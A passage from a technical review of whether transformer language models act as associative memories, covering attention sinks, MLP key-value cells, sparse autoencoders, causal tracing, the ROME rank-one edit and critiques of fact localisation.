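A model's errors could distinguish these possibilities. Because of crosstalk, a wrong answer from an outer-product memory should tend to be the one stored under a key similar to the cue. A system that has failed to learn a fact should guess or give the most common answer. Invented biographies suit this test because all universities are equally common in them. An experiment could give some people nearly identical names, keep the number of bits the same, and check whether the model names one person's university when asked about the other. It could also teach new people to a model that is already at capacity and check whether the model forgets those with similar names first. The usual bit counts can't show any of this because they use only the probability of the right answer.

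The evidence from released models is only suggestive. Li found that models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names, after allowing for citations. The difference could come from interference between similar keys, or from training text in which one name refers to several people.

When models from different companies both got an obscure question wrong, their answers matched only about 2% of the time on average. They should match more often if models confuse facts mainly because of similarities they all learn from the same kinds of text. Keys that overlap by chance in each model would explain the low rate, but so would independent guessing.

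Smith and colleagues observed errors that look more like a fallback on common answers. The smallest Llama model returned one well-known book eight times, with different years, when asked for references on political science. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model generated a fictitious author called Smith for all 24 topics. An associative memory can make such errors by retrieving a strong memory instead of the right one, but a model with no memory of the right reference could produce the same list from word frequencies alone. An experiment to distinguish these explanations would have to vary the similarity of facts while holding their frequency constant.

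## What attention heads and MLP neurons in trained language models respond to

Researchers measure bit counts and error patterns from a model's outputs alone. They can also examine a trained model's internals by running ordinary text through it and recording how each attention head distributes its weight and which inputs activate each hidden unit of an MLP layer. If these parts work as associative memories, heads should attend to tokens that match their queries, and hidden units should respond to recognisable cues and contribute useful answers.

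### How widely BERT's heads spread their attention

Ramsauer and colleagues examined the heads of BERT, a 2018 transformer from Google that reads a whole passage at once and fills in missing words. For each head, they counted the fewest tokens whose softmax weights add up to 0.90. Weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.12 and 0.08, for example, give a count of 3. They took the median count over many inputs and sorted the heads into four classes. For an input of 512 tokens, the classes are:

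| Class | Tokens that hold 90% of the weight | Layers where the class was common |
|---|---|---|
| I | more than 256 | the first |
| II | 65 to 256 | 3 to 5 |
| III | 17 to 64 | the last few |
| IV | 16 or fewer | 6 to 8 |

Ramsauer and colleagues treated the count as the size of a metastable state and concluded that most heads operate in such states.

The theory can describe all of these results through the length and separation of the keys. But it did not predict which heads would average or how widely, because it doesn't determine which keys and queries training produces. Every possible count falls into one of the four classes, so no result could have contradicted the theory. The count also comes from a single softmax, while a metastable state is a point that repeated updates converge to.

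One of the paper's own proposals weakens the memory interpretation of the heads that average most widely. Ramsauer and colleagues suggested replacing these heads with fixed bell-shaped averages that depend only on a token's position. In BERT-base, each head would then need 1,024 parameters to set its attention weights, compared with 98,304 in its query and key matrices. If such a replacement works, the original head didn't need to compare queries with keys, and a head that doesn't make this comparison isn't an associative memory.

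They also trained a smaller BERT and tracked the counts during training. After about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, many heads in the middle layers switched to attending to only a few tokens, just as the loss dropped sharply. The switch may have caused the drop, but the timing alone can't establish this.

### Heads that attend to the first token

A low count doesn't prove that a head is retrieving useful information either. In many language models, most heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head with 90% of its weight there has a count of 1, the same as a head that puts 90% of its weight on a single relevant token.

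Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average in Llama 3.1, a family of open models that Meta released in 2024. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one.

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token matches its query. It can still contribute almost nothing by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe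 and almost none elsewhere.

The attention sink fits the key-value account of attention, as a default entry whose value is near zero. It fits the Hopfield account less well. If values equal keys, an entry that has the largest overlap with most queries will usually be a long vector, and retrieval returns that vector. A vector of zeros has zero overlap with every query, so it receives most of the attention only when all the other overlaps are clearly negative.

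Some of the 78% of Llama heads counted as sinks may still look things up. Suppose a head attends to a matching token at one position in ten and to the first token at the rest. Its average weight on the first token is about 90%, so it counts as a sink head even though it performs a useful lookup whenever there is a match.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much. Each attention layer averages vectors from different positions, and repeated averaging can make those vectors hard to tell apart. They trained models of about 120 million parameters with different input lengths, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Sinks were almost absent with 128-token inputs and became common with longer ones, as this account predicts.

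In another test, they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change affected the vectors at other positions much more when the start marker was missing. This is weaker evidence, because removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. In one of their small models, trained with the marker always present, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Newer designs suggest that a head needs a way to do nothing, but that this doesn't have to be a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that multiplies each head's output by factors computed from the current token. The gate eliminated sinks in models of 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), it reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. With the context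 extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark, compared with 31.7 without the gate. A gate that applied the same score to every head left 30.1% of attention on the first token, so heads apparently need to switch off independently.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a different method, which *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes. They add a trained constant $b$ to the softmax:

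$$a_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j)+\exp(b)},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than 1, as if the memory had an extra entry with a value of zero.

Some heads, however, use a sink to broadcast one vector to many positions. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from heads that use a sink to do nothing. The attention weights look the same in both cases, but the value vectors differ. Suppose a head that does nothing puts 95% of its weight on the sink and has an output of length at most 0.1. If no value vector is longer than 1, the sink's value vector can have length at most 0.16. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of normal length, and the head adds nearly the same vector at every position.

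Fesser and colleagues found blank sinks mostly in the early and middle layers of DINOv2, a family of image models, and broadcasting sinks mostly in the deeper layers. Gating eliminated the blank sinks but increased the number of broadcasting ones. They did not test language models, so the proportions in language models are unknown. For models that process both images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis reporting that the sink carries global information and influences the output. A broadcasting head retrieves much the same content whatever the query, so its output doesn't depend on finding a match.

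### Examples in the prompt as a retrieval cue

One recent paper tests a retrieval theory on the internal vectors of a trained language model. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, propose a modern Hopfield network in which the context favours some memories before the query selects among them. In the version they tested, the score of memory $\zeta_\mu$ is

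$$r_\mu=\zeta_\mu\cdot q+\lambda\,\zeta_\mu\cdot\bar c,$$

where $q$ is the query, $\bar c$ represents the context, and $\lambda$ sets how much the context counts. A context that favours the right memory increases its lead over the others, which makes retrieval more accurate.

They applied this formula to Llama-3-8B. The stored patterns were the vectors the model uses to score each vocabulary token at the output, rather than the keys of any attention head. They set $q$ to the model's internal vector for a question asked without examples, and $\bar c$ to the average change in that vector when worked examples preceded the question. On SST-2, a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the formula chose the right label up to 86% of the time, compared with about 95% for the model itself with examples in the prompt.

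The 86% is the best result over many combinations of layers and values of $\lambda$. Accuracy was much lower on two tasks, one with four labels and one with six, where the model itself also did worse. For factual questions, a context vector from correct examples made the right answer more likely, and one from deliberately wrong examples shifted probability towards other answers.

The formula is the dot product of $\zeta_\mu$ with $q+\lambda\bar c$, so the test amounts to adding one fixed vector to the model's internal state and finding the token that scores highest. If $\lambda=1$ and both vectors come from the same layer, the sum differs from the model's state when it is given examples only by the part of the change that varies between questions. The result on SST-2 suggests that examples shift most questions in a similar direction, which would be true under many theories. Choraria and colleagues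 also left out the theory's competition between memories and its feedback from retrieval to context.

They also found that examples narrowed the model's prediction in later layers from a wide range of tokens to the possible labels. They interpret this as context selecting a region of memory. But any model that has learned from the examples to answer with a label must narrow its prediction this way.

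### Patterns that activate MLP cells

The best-known study of what MLP layers respond to is by Geva and colleagues. They call each hidden unit, with its key and value, a memory cell. They sampled 160 cells at random, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

For each cell, graduate students in language processing read the 25 sentence prefixes with the highest activation out of all those in the training data. The sentence "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". The students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

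The students found at least one pattern for every cell, with an average of 3.6 per cell. These patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. One cell in the first layer responded most strongly to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 up, more of the patterns concerned meaning. A cell in layer 13 responded to unfinished time ranges, and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

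A second test on 1,600 cells supported this difference between layers. Geva and colleagues removed the first token, the last token or a random token from each of a cell's top 50 prefixes. Removing the last token changed the cell's activation more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

These results match the idea of keys as cues, but the standard for a pattern was lenient, requiring only three similar prefixes among 25. Although that many would be unlikely in a random sample, the 25 prefixes that lie farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other, even if that direction acquired no meaning during training. A stronger test would include cells with random weights.

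To test the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output embeddings, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the highest-scoring token was the actual next word after the prefix that activated the cell most. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

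That baseline is calculated as if all of the roughly 270,000 tokens were equally likely to come next. Since "the" alone makes up several percent of English text, a cell that always ranked it first would score far above 0.0004%. The 3.5% would look less impressive against a baseline that used word frequencies.

The values that most strongly favour one token give stronger evidence that a cell's key and value are related. Geva and colleagues selected the 100 values that gave their top token the highest probability, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, the top token was the word that followed at least one of the 50 prefixes that activated the cell most. One cell in layer 15 favoured "part", which followed 92% of its top prefixes, including one that ended with "owing in large". Another cell favoured "jail", which followed only 4% of its top prefixes.

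The values in early layers may still be useful despite their low agreement. They could contain information that later layers have to transform before it corresponds to any output token.

### Predictions that no single cell makes

Geva and colleagues then studied how cells combine, using 4,000 prefixes from text outside the training data. A typical prefix activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 cells in a layer. In every layer, the top token of the combined output differed from the top token of every individual cell for at least 68% of prefixes.

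This can happen because the layer adds the values. Suppose one cell gives "London" a score of 3 and "Paris" 2, while another gives "Lyon" 3 and "Paris" 2. The sum is 4 for "Paris" and 3 for each of the others, so "Paris" has the highest total even though neither cell ranks it first. Nichani and colleagues used the same principle to prove that attention can combine the answers for a subject with the answers for a relation.

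The 68% figure shows that the layers don't usually store each fact in its own neuron. If they did, the neuron for a fact would dominate the output whenever the fact was needed, and the layer's prediction would match that neuron's. The bit counts also imply that facts share parameters. The evidence is strongest for the upper layers, where values correspond more closely to output tokens.

Most words in a Wikipedia article don't complete a fact, so these averages can't rule out that a few cells each store one. But the cases where a cell's top token matched the layer's prediction don't look like stored facts. The word to be predicted was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of these cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual cells may store very common patterns, which don't require combining several cells.

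Each layer also combines its prediction with the output of earlier layers. For about a third of inputs, the model's final prediction was already the top candidate in the bottom few layers. Later MLP layers usually left the top candidate in place, even when their own output ranked another token highest. When the top candidate did change, the new one was rarely the MLP layer's own top token. More often, it was a third token that scored well in both the existing prediction and the layer's output. An MLP layer therefore usually adjusts an existing prediction, whereas a Hopfield network replaces its state with what it retrieves.

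### MLP cells and sparse autoencoder features

If facts and concepts are spread over many cells, examining individual cells may not reveal them. A network can represent more features than it has hidden units by giving each feature its own combination of units, an arrangement called superposition. One unit then responds to several unrelated features. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity using only a few directions at a time from a large set. A transcoder is similar but learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

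Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much these methods improve on the original MLP cells. They compared them in five language models on a standard benchmark. They also tested a version that kept only the ten most active cells for each token, and a model with random weights. For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the main results were:

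| Measure | Model | All MLP cells | Ten most active cells | Sparse autoencoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | Gemma | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| | Llama | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Detection of known concepts | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| | Llama | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Share of output variance reproduced | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
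| | Llama | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

For the first measure, a language model read texts that activated a feature, described the feature, and used that description to predict which new texts would activate it. The second measure tested whether a simple classifier could detect properties such as sentiment from the features' activity.

The autoencoders scored slightly higher than the MLP cells on these measures, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The autoencoders were better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues found that this score was unstable. The MLP cells split a single simple concept across many features less often.

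Ye and colleagues conclude that MLP cells are a strong baseline for this kind of research. But the random model's score weakens any claim that the cells are interpretable because they store memories. In Gemma, the random model scored 0.68 for descriptions, close to the trained cells' 0.71. Since the random model could not have stored anything, much of the score must come from regularities in the text or from the method of measurement.

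Both methods did less well when a human checked them. One author read the ten texts that most activated each of 50 MLP neurons, 50 autoencoder features and 50 transcoder features from Gemma, without knowing which of the three types each set of texts came from. The author found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. The transcoder's advantage came mostly from features that responded to surface details such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

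Geva and colleagues found patterns in every cell they examined, but they counted any pattern that appeared in at least three of 25 prefixes. Ye and colleagues used a stricter standard and a newer model, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results is due to the standard and how much to the model.

The methods scored similarly but often found different features. Ye and colleagues compared the 9,216 value vectors in one Gemma layer with the 16,384 output directions of its transcoder. Only 527 pairs were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For 41% of the value vectors and 66% of the transcoder directions, the best match had a similarity below 0.3.

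The transcoder may have separated features that the MLP cells mix together, or it may have introduced features that the model doesn't use. Some unmatched features on both sides responded to recognisable concepts, so we can't use interpretability to tell which explanation is right.

### What the strongest activations leave out

All the descriptions above are based on the inputs that activate a cell most. Geva and colleagues examined 25 prefixes per cell, but 10% to 50% of cells are active at a time, so an average cell is active on at least 10 million prefixes in the training data. A cell that responds most strongly to television shows could also respond weakly to many other subjects, and together such weak responses could affect the layer's output more than the strong ones.

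The results from Gemma and Llama suggest that weaker activations matter. Keeping only the ten most active cells made the features easier to describe but reproduced just 16% and 24% of the variance in the layers' outputs, so most of what these layers added to the residual stream came from the other cells.

Examining neurons one at a time can also miss a memory that several of them share. Suppose one neuron responds to military bases and time ranges, and another to time ranges and television shows. Activity in just one of them doesn't identify a time range, but activity in both does. The network of Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues stores each memory this way, as a combination of active neurons, so a list of each neuron's top inputs would miss many memories that the network can recall.

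A clear pattern also doesn't show that a model uses the cell. Other cells may cancel the vector it adds, or later layers may not use it. The benchmark that Ye and colleagues used includes a test of whether editing features can change one attribute of an entity, such as a country's capital. In Gemma, the edits succeeded about 1% of the time with MLP cells and 0.2% with autoencoder features, even though the descriptions of both sets of features scored above 0.7 for accuracy.

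## Experiments that alter a model to find and change stored facts

Researchers find out which parts of a model affect its answers by changing its internal vectors or weights and measuring how the output changes. The results bear on three separate claims: that one can write to an MLP matrix as an associative memory, that MLP layers store a model's facts, and that each fact has a single location. Much of the dispute in this field comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

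### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. They applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle", they ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record the vector at every layer and token position.
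2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" rises in the restored run, the restored vector carries information that the answer depends on. Repeating this run for every layer and position maps where that information passes.

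Across 1,000 facts that the model could complete correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, around layer 15, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring vectors just before the answer also had a large effect, as expected, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new discovery.

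Meng and colleagues compared the parts of a layer by restoring only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. They had to restore ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect, an early sign that no single layer supplies a fact.

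A restored vector also brings back the subject's identity, which the noise had obscured, so a high score doesn't prove that the vector contains "Seattle". To address this, Meng and colleagues again restored a vector at the subject's last token, but kept the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The low-layer vectors evidently identify the subject, and the MLP layers above them add something needed to produce the answer.

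### The rank-one edit

To test whether the weights of these layers hold facts, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a linear associative memory $W$. The key $k$ is the vector of all hidden-unit outputs, and the value is $Wk$, the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. A fact is therefore spread over many hidden units, whereas the earlier key-value reading gave each unit its own key and value.

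An edit must make a chosen key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$ and change the outputs for other keys $k_1,\dots,k_n$ as little as possible. Let $\Delta$ be the change to the matrix and $r=v_*-Wk_*$ the difference between the value wanted and the value that $W$ now returns. The problem is to minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\Delta k_i\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\Delta k_*=r.$$

Write $C=\sum_i k_ik_i^\top$, and let $\Lambda$ be a vector of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $\Delta C=\Lambda k_*^\top$, so $\Delta=\Lambda k_*^\top C^{-1}$ if $C$ has an inverse. The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

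$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

This update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. It has the same form as the term that a new key-value pair adds to an outer-product memory, except that $C^{-1}$ turns the update away from directions that other keys use heavily.

As an example, take a matrix that maps $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, and suppose the first key occurs nine times as often as the second. Then

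$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $k_*=(1,1)$ currently returns $(1,1)$, and the edit should make it return $(1,3)$, so $r=(0,2)$. Since $C^{-1}k_*=(1/9,1)$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*=10/9$, the row vector is $(0.1,0.9)$ and the new matrix is

$$W+\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1.2&1.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

It returns $(1,3)$ for the new key, as required. The output for the common key moves by only 0.2, while the output for the rare key moves by 1.8. Weighted by how often each key occurs, the squared changes total 3.6. Without $C^{-1}$, both outputs would move by 1 and the total would be 10. The edit therefore changes the outputs for common keys less, partly by changing those for rare keys more.

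Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. They compute $k_*$ by averaging the hidden-unit outputs at the subject's last token over 50 short random prefixes. They use gradient descent to find $v_*$, an MLP output that makes the rest of the model predict the new answer. They also penalize changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the edit preserves the model's representation of what kind of thing the subject is.

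"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests the editing method ROME on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset built for the paper. In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more probable than the original for 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answer should not change, the original answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the edited statements but reduced the score for similar subjects to 40.4%. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, and it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before.

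### What a successful edit proves

The derivation doesn't assume that $W$ stored any facts beforehand. The formula makes a chosen key return a chosen vector even if $W$ is random, and gradient descent has already selected a vector that produces the new answer. The edit is therefore almost certain to succeed on the edited statement.

The other scores are more informative because they depend on the keys the model produces. For an edit to apply to other sentences about the same subject without affecting other subjects, the model must produce similar keys for sentences about one subject and distinct keys for different subjects. The results show that the keys meet this condition well enough for ROME to write to an MLP matrix as an associative memory. The paraphrase test was lenient, though, because its prompts always kept the exact wording of the subject, and ROME takes its key from the subject's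 last token.

The edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged. Ordinary training has the same limitation, known as the reversal curse.

### Enriching the subject, then extracting the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account of how a fact reaches the output. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021), each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly.

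The first experiment blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to selected earlier positions, over a window of several layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation, such as "is owned by", therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

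The vector at the subject's last token accumulates the subject's attributes. Geva and colleagues compared this vector with the output vector of every vocabulary token and examined the 50 best matches. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting the MLP outputs at this position to zero for ten early layers reduced that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

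Attention then extracts the attribute needed to complete the prompt. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position promoted the model's final answer most strongly, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was doing more than copying the top item from that vector.

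In associative memory terms, the early MLP layers use the subject as a key to retrieve information from weight memory, and the result becomes an entry in context memory. The attention softmax can only select a position, but the subject's position holds many attributes. Which attribute is retrieved must therefore depend on which heads attend to the subject and what their value and output matrices pass on.

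Some attention heads store facts in their value and output matrices. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's matrices linked a token of the subject directly to the answer, ranking it among the top ten. This fits the capacity theorems, which allow attention to hold facts.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads" that attend to the relation and largely ignore the subject, which complicates the picture of a query that selects one attribute. Given a prompt about a capital, such a head would raise the scores of many capitals, and other heads would have to supply the country-specific part. This mechanism explains why wrong answers of the right type often appear among a model's top candidates. It also resembles the attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues.

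These experiments give reasonable support to the claim that MLP layers store facts. A prompt about Iron Man doesn't mention Marvel, so the association has to come from trained parameters, and most such associations disappear when the early MLP outputs are set to zero. Zeroing ten layers' outputs is crude and could also disrupt processing that later layers rely on. But doing the same to attention did much less harm, and the tracing results point to the same part of the model. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that only MLP layers store facts.

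### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer other than the one where tracing locates it. The paper used 652 facts in GPT-J to test whether editing works best in the layer that tracing identifies, as it should if the fact is stored there. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. Yet ROME's edits at layer 6 achieved, on average, 99% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability, and its edits at every other layer tested except the last averaged more than 96%.

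The correlation between a fact's tracing score and the success of its edit was $-0.13$ at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

The scores were so close to the maximum that they varied little within a layer, leaving little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most clearly in an artificial task that, like tracing, required the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

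Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which can explain why an edit works even in a layer that played no part in the original fact. Suppose three MLP layers add 2, 3 and 2 to the score of "Seattle", and a fourth adds nothing. If an edit makes the fourth layer add 10 to the score of "Paris", the answer changes to "Paris". The old association remains in the other three layers, which still add 7 to the score of "Seattle".

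*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) extended the criticism by searching for the best edit at a given location. In their example, optimal edits at random locations could be as effective as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the edited component originally produced the behaviour.

Hase and colleagues defend tracing by arguing that it answers a different question, that of where a model's internal vectors carry information about the fact. Tracing also correctly singled out the subject's last token, which is the best position for a ROME edit. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact, and never claimed that each fact belongs to one particular layer. The success of edits across so many layers fits their conjecture well.

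### Several routes to the same answer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, June 2026) examined which layers a model needs to recall a fact. The experiments used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

They first tested how early the model could stop processing the subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they took the vectors at the subject's tokens after a given layer and used them unchanged in all later layers. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" averaged 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

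Then they looked for layers that the subject could skip. They passed Merkel's vectors directly from one chosen layer to another and gave the skipped layers the vectors of a different person, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. They continued until they found a short sequence of layers that was enough to produce the right answer.

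| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps in the sequence, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Sequences that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with an alternative sequence | 80% | 83% |
| Average steps in the alternative | 9.5 | 10.5 |

In about a third of cases, the researchers could also join the start of one sequence to the end of the other and still get the right answer. Most facts therefore don't depend on one particular set of layers. The evidence for non-adjacent layers is much stronger in Qwen, because two-thirds of the main sequences in Llama consisted of adjacent layers.

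Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model might use these alternative, deeper layers only when an experiment blocks the usual route. Their method also tests whole layers, including attention, and a layer can be necessary because it converts a vector into a form that later layers can use. So even when a computation is spread over six layers, the fact may be stored in only some of them.

They suggest that this distinction explains the mismatch found by Hase and colleagues. An edit can succeed by changing a necessary step in how the model processes the subject, regardless of where it stores the fact.

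### The same site in diffusion language models

The causal mask could explain why the subject's last token matters so much. In an ordinary language model, this is the first position that can combine all the words of the subject's name. Masked diffusion language models have no causal mask. They start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides.

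Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and in two ordinary language models of similar size. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLP layers. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at that token and in the early to middle layers, although the best layers for editing didn't exactly match those found by tracing. LLaDA provides the stronger evidence because Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model.

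The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model answered with equal confidence. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) reports weaker but detectable traces at the same site when a model receives the prompt as speech instead of text.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, examined the site in LLaDA more closely. They hid the subject instead of adding noise to it, then restored parts of the model's first nine layers. Restoring all nine layers recovered 94% of the lost probability. Restoring MLP layers 2 to 9 together recovered 78%, but no single MLP layer accounted for more than about 3%.

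They also found that the usual practice of restoring ten layers at a time can mislead. It produced a second peak in LLaDA's upper layers, but testing those layers one by one showed only many small contributions. Meng and colleagues also restored ten layers at a time for their MLP results, so a peak in such a map can come from small effects adding up across layers rather than from a place where the model stores the fact.

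The evidence from both kinds of model therefore suggests that a fact does not have a single location. The main region is the early to middle layers at the subject's last token, but many layers within it contribute, and other layers can often substitute for them.

Guo and colleagues also found that the key differs in LLaDA, where the first attention layer copies the wording of the relation into the subject's position before the MLP layers look up the fact. When they let the subject's tokens attend only to the relation, the attention layer kept 84% of its effect. The key for a fact would then depend on both the subject and how the question is phrased.

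### Knowledge neurons and token patterns

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues took localisation further, reporting that they could trace a fact in BERT to two to five hidden units, which they called "knowledge neurons", and that switching these off made the right answer less likely. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron for singular "this" and "that" and another for plural "these" and "those". By the search's own measures, grammar was as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers.

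The search finds so few neurons partly because it adjusts a threshold until two to five remain. Switching off the grammar neurons also had a limited effect, changing at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. In earlier tests, editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require them. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" that reflect which words occur together, and that these patterns are not knowledge.

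They made a similar case against ROME. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

These failures are serious if knowledge means something that a model can restate and reason with, but they are much less of a problem for the theory of associative memory. The theory predicts both, because a forward association doesn't create a reverse one and "tooth pain" produces a different key from "toothache". It also doesn't require grammar and facts to be stored in separate places, since a key-value memory can store any regular pairing. The results are evidence against single neurons being the unit of storage, as were the bit counts and the inspection of MLP cells.

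### Why edits fail to carry over

The rank-one formula determines how far an edit spreads. For any other key $k$, the output of the edited matrix changes by

$$\Delta k=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\;r.$$

The size of the change depends on how similar $k$ is to the edited key, not on logical connections between facts. An edit can therefore fail to update a fact that it implies and damage an unrelated fact that has a similar key.

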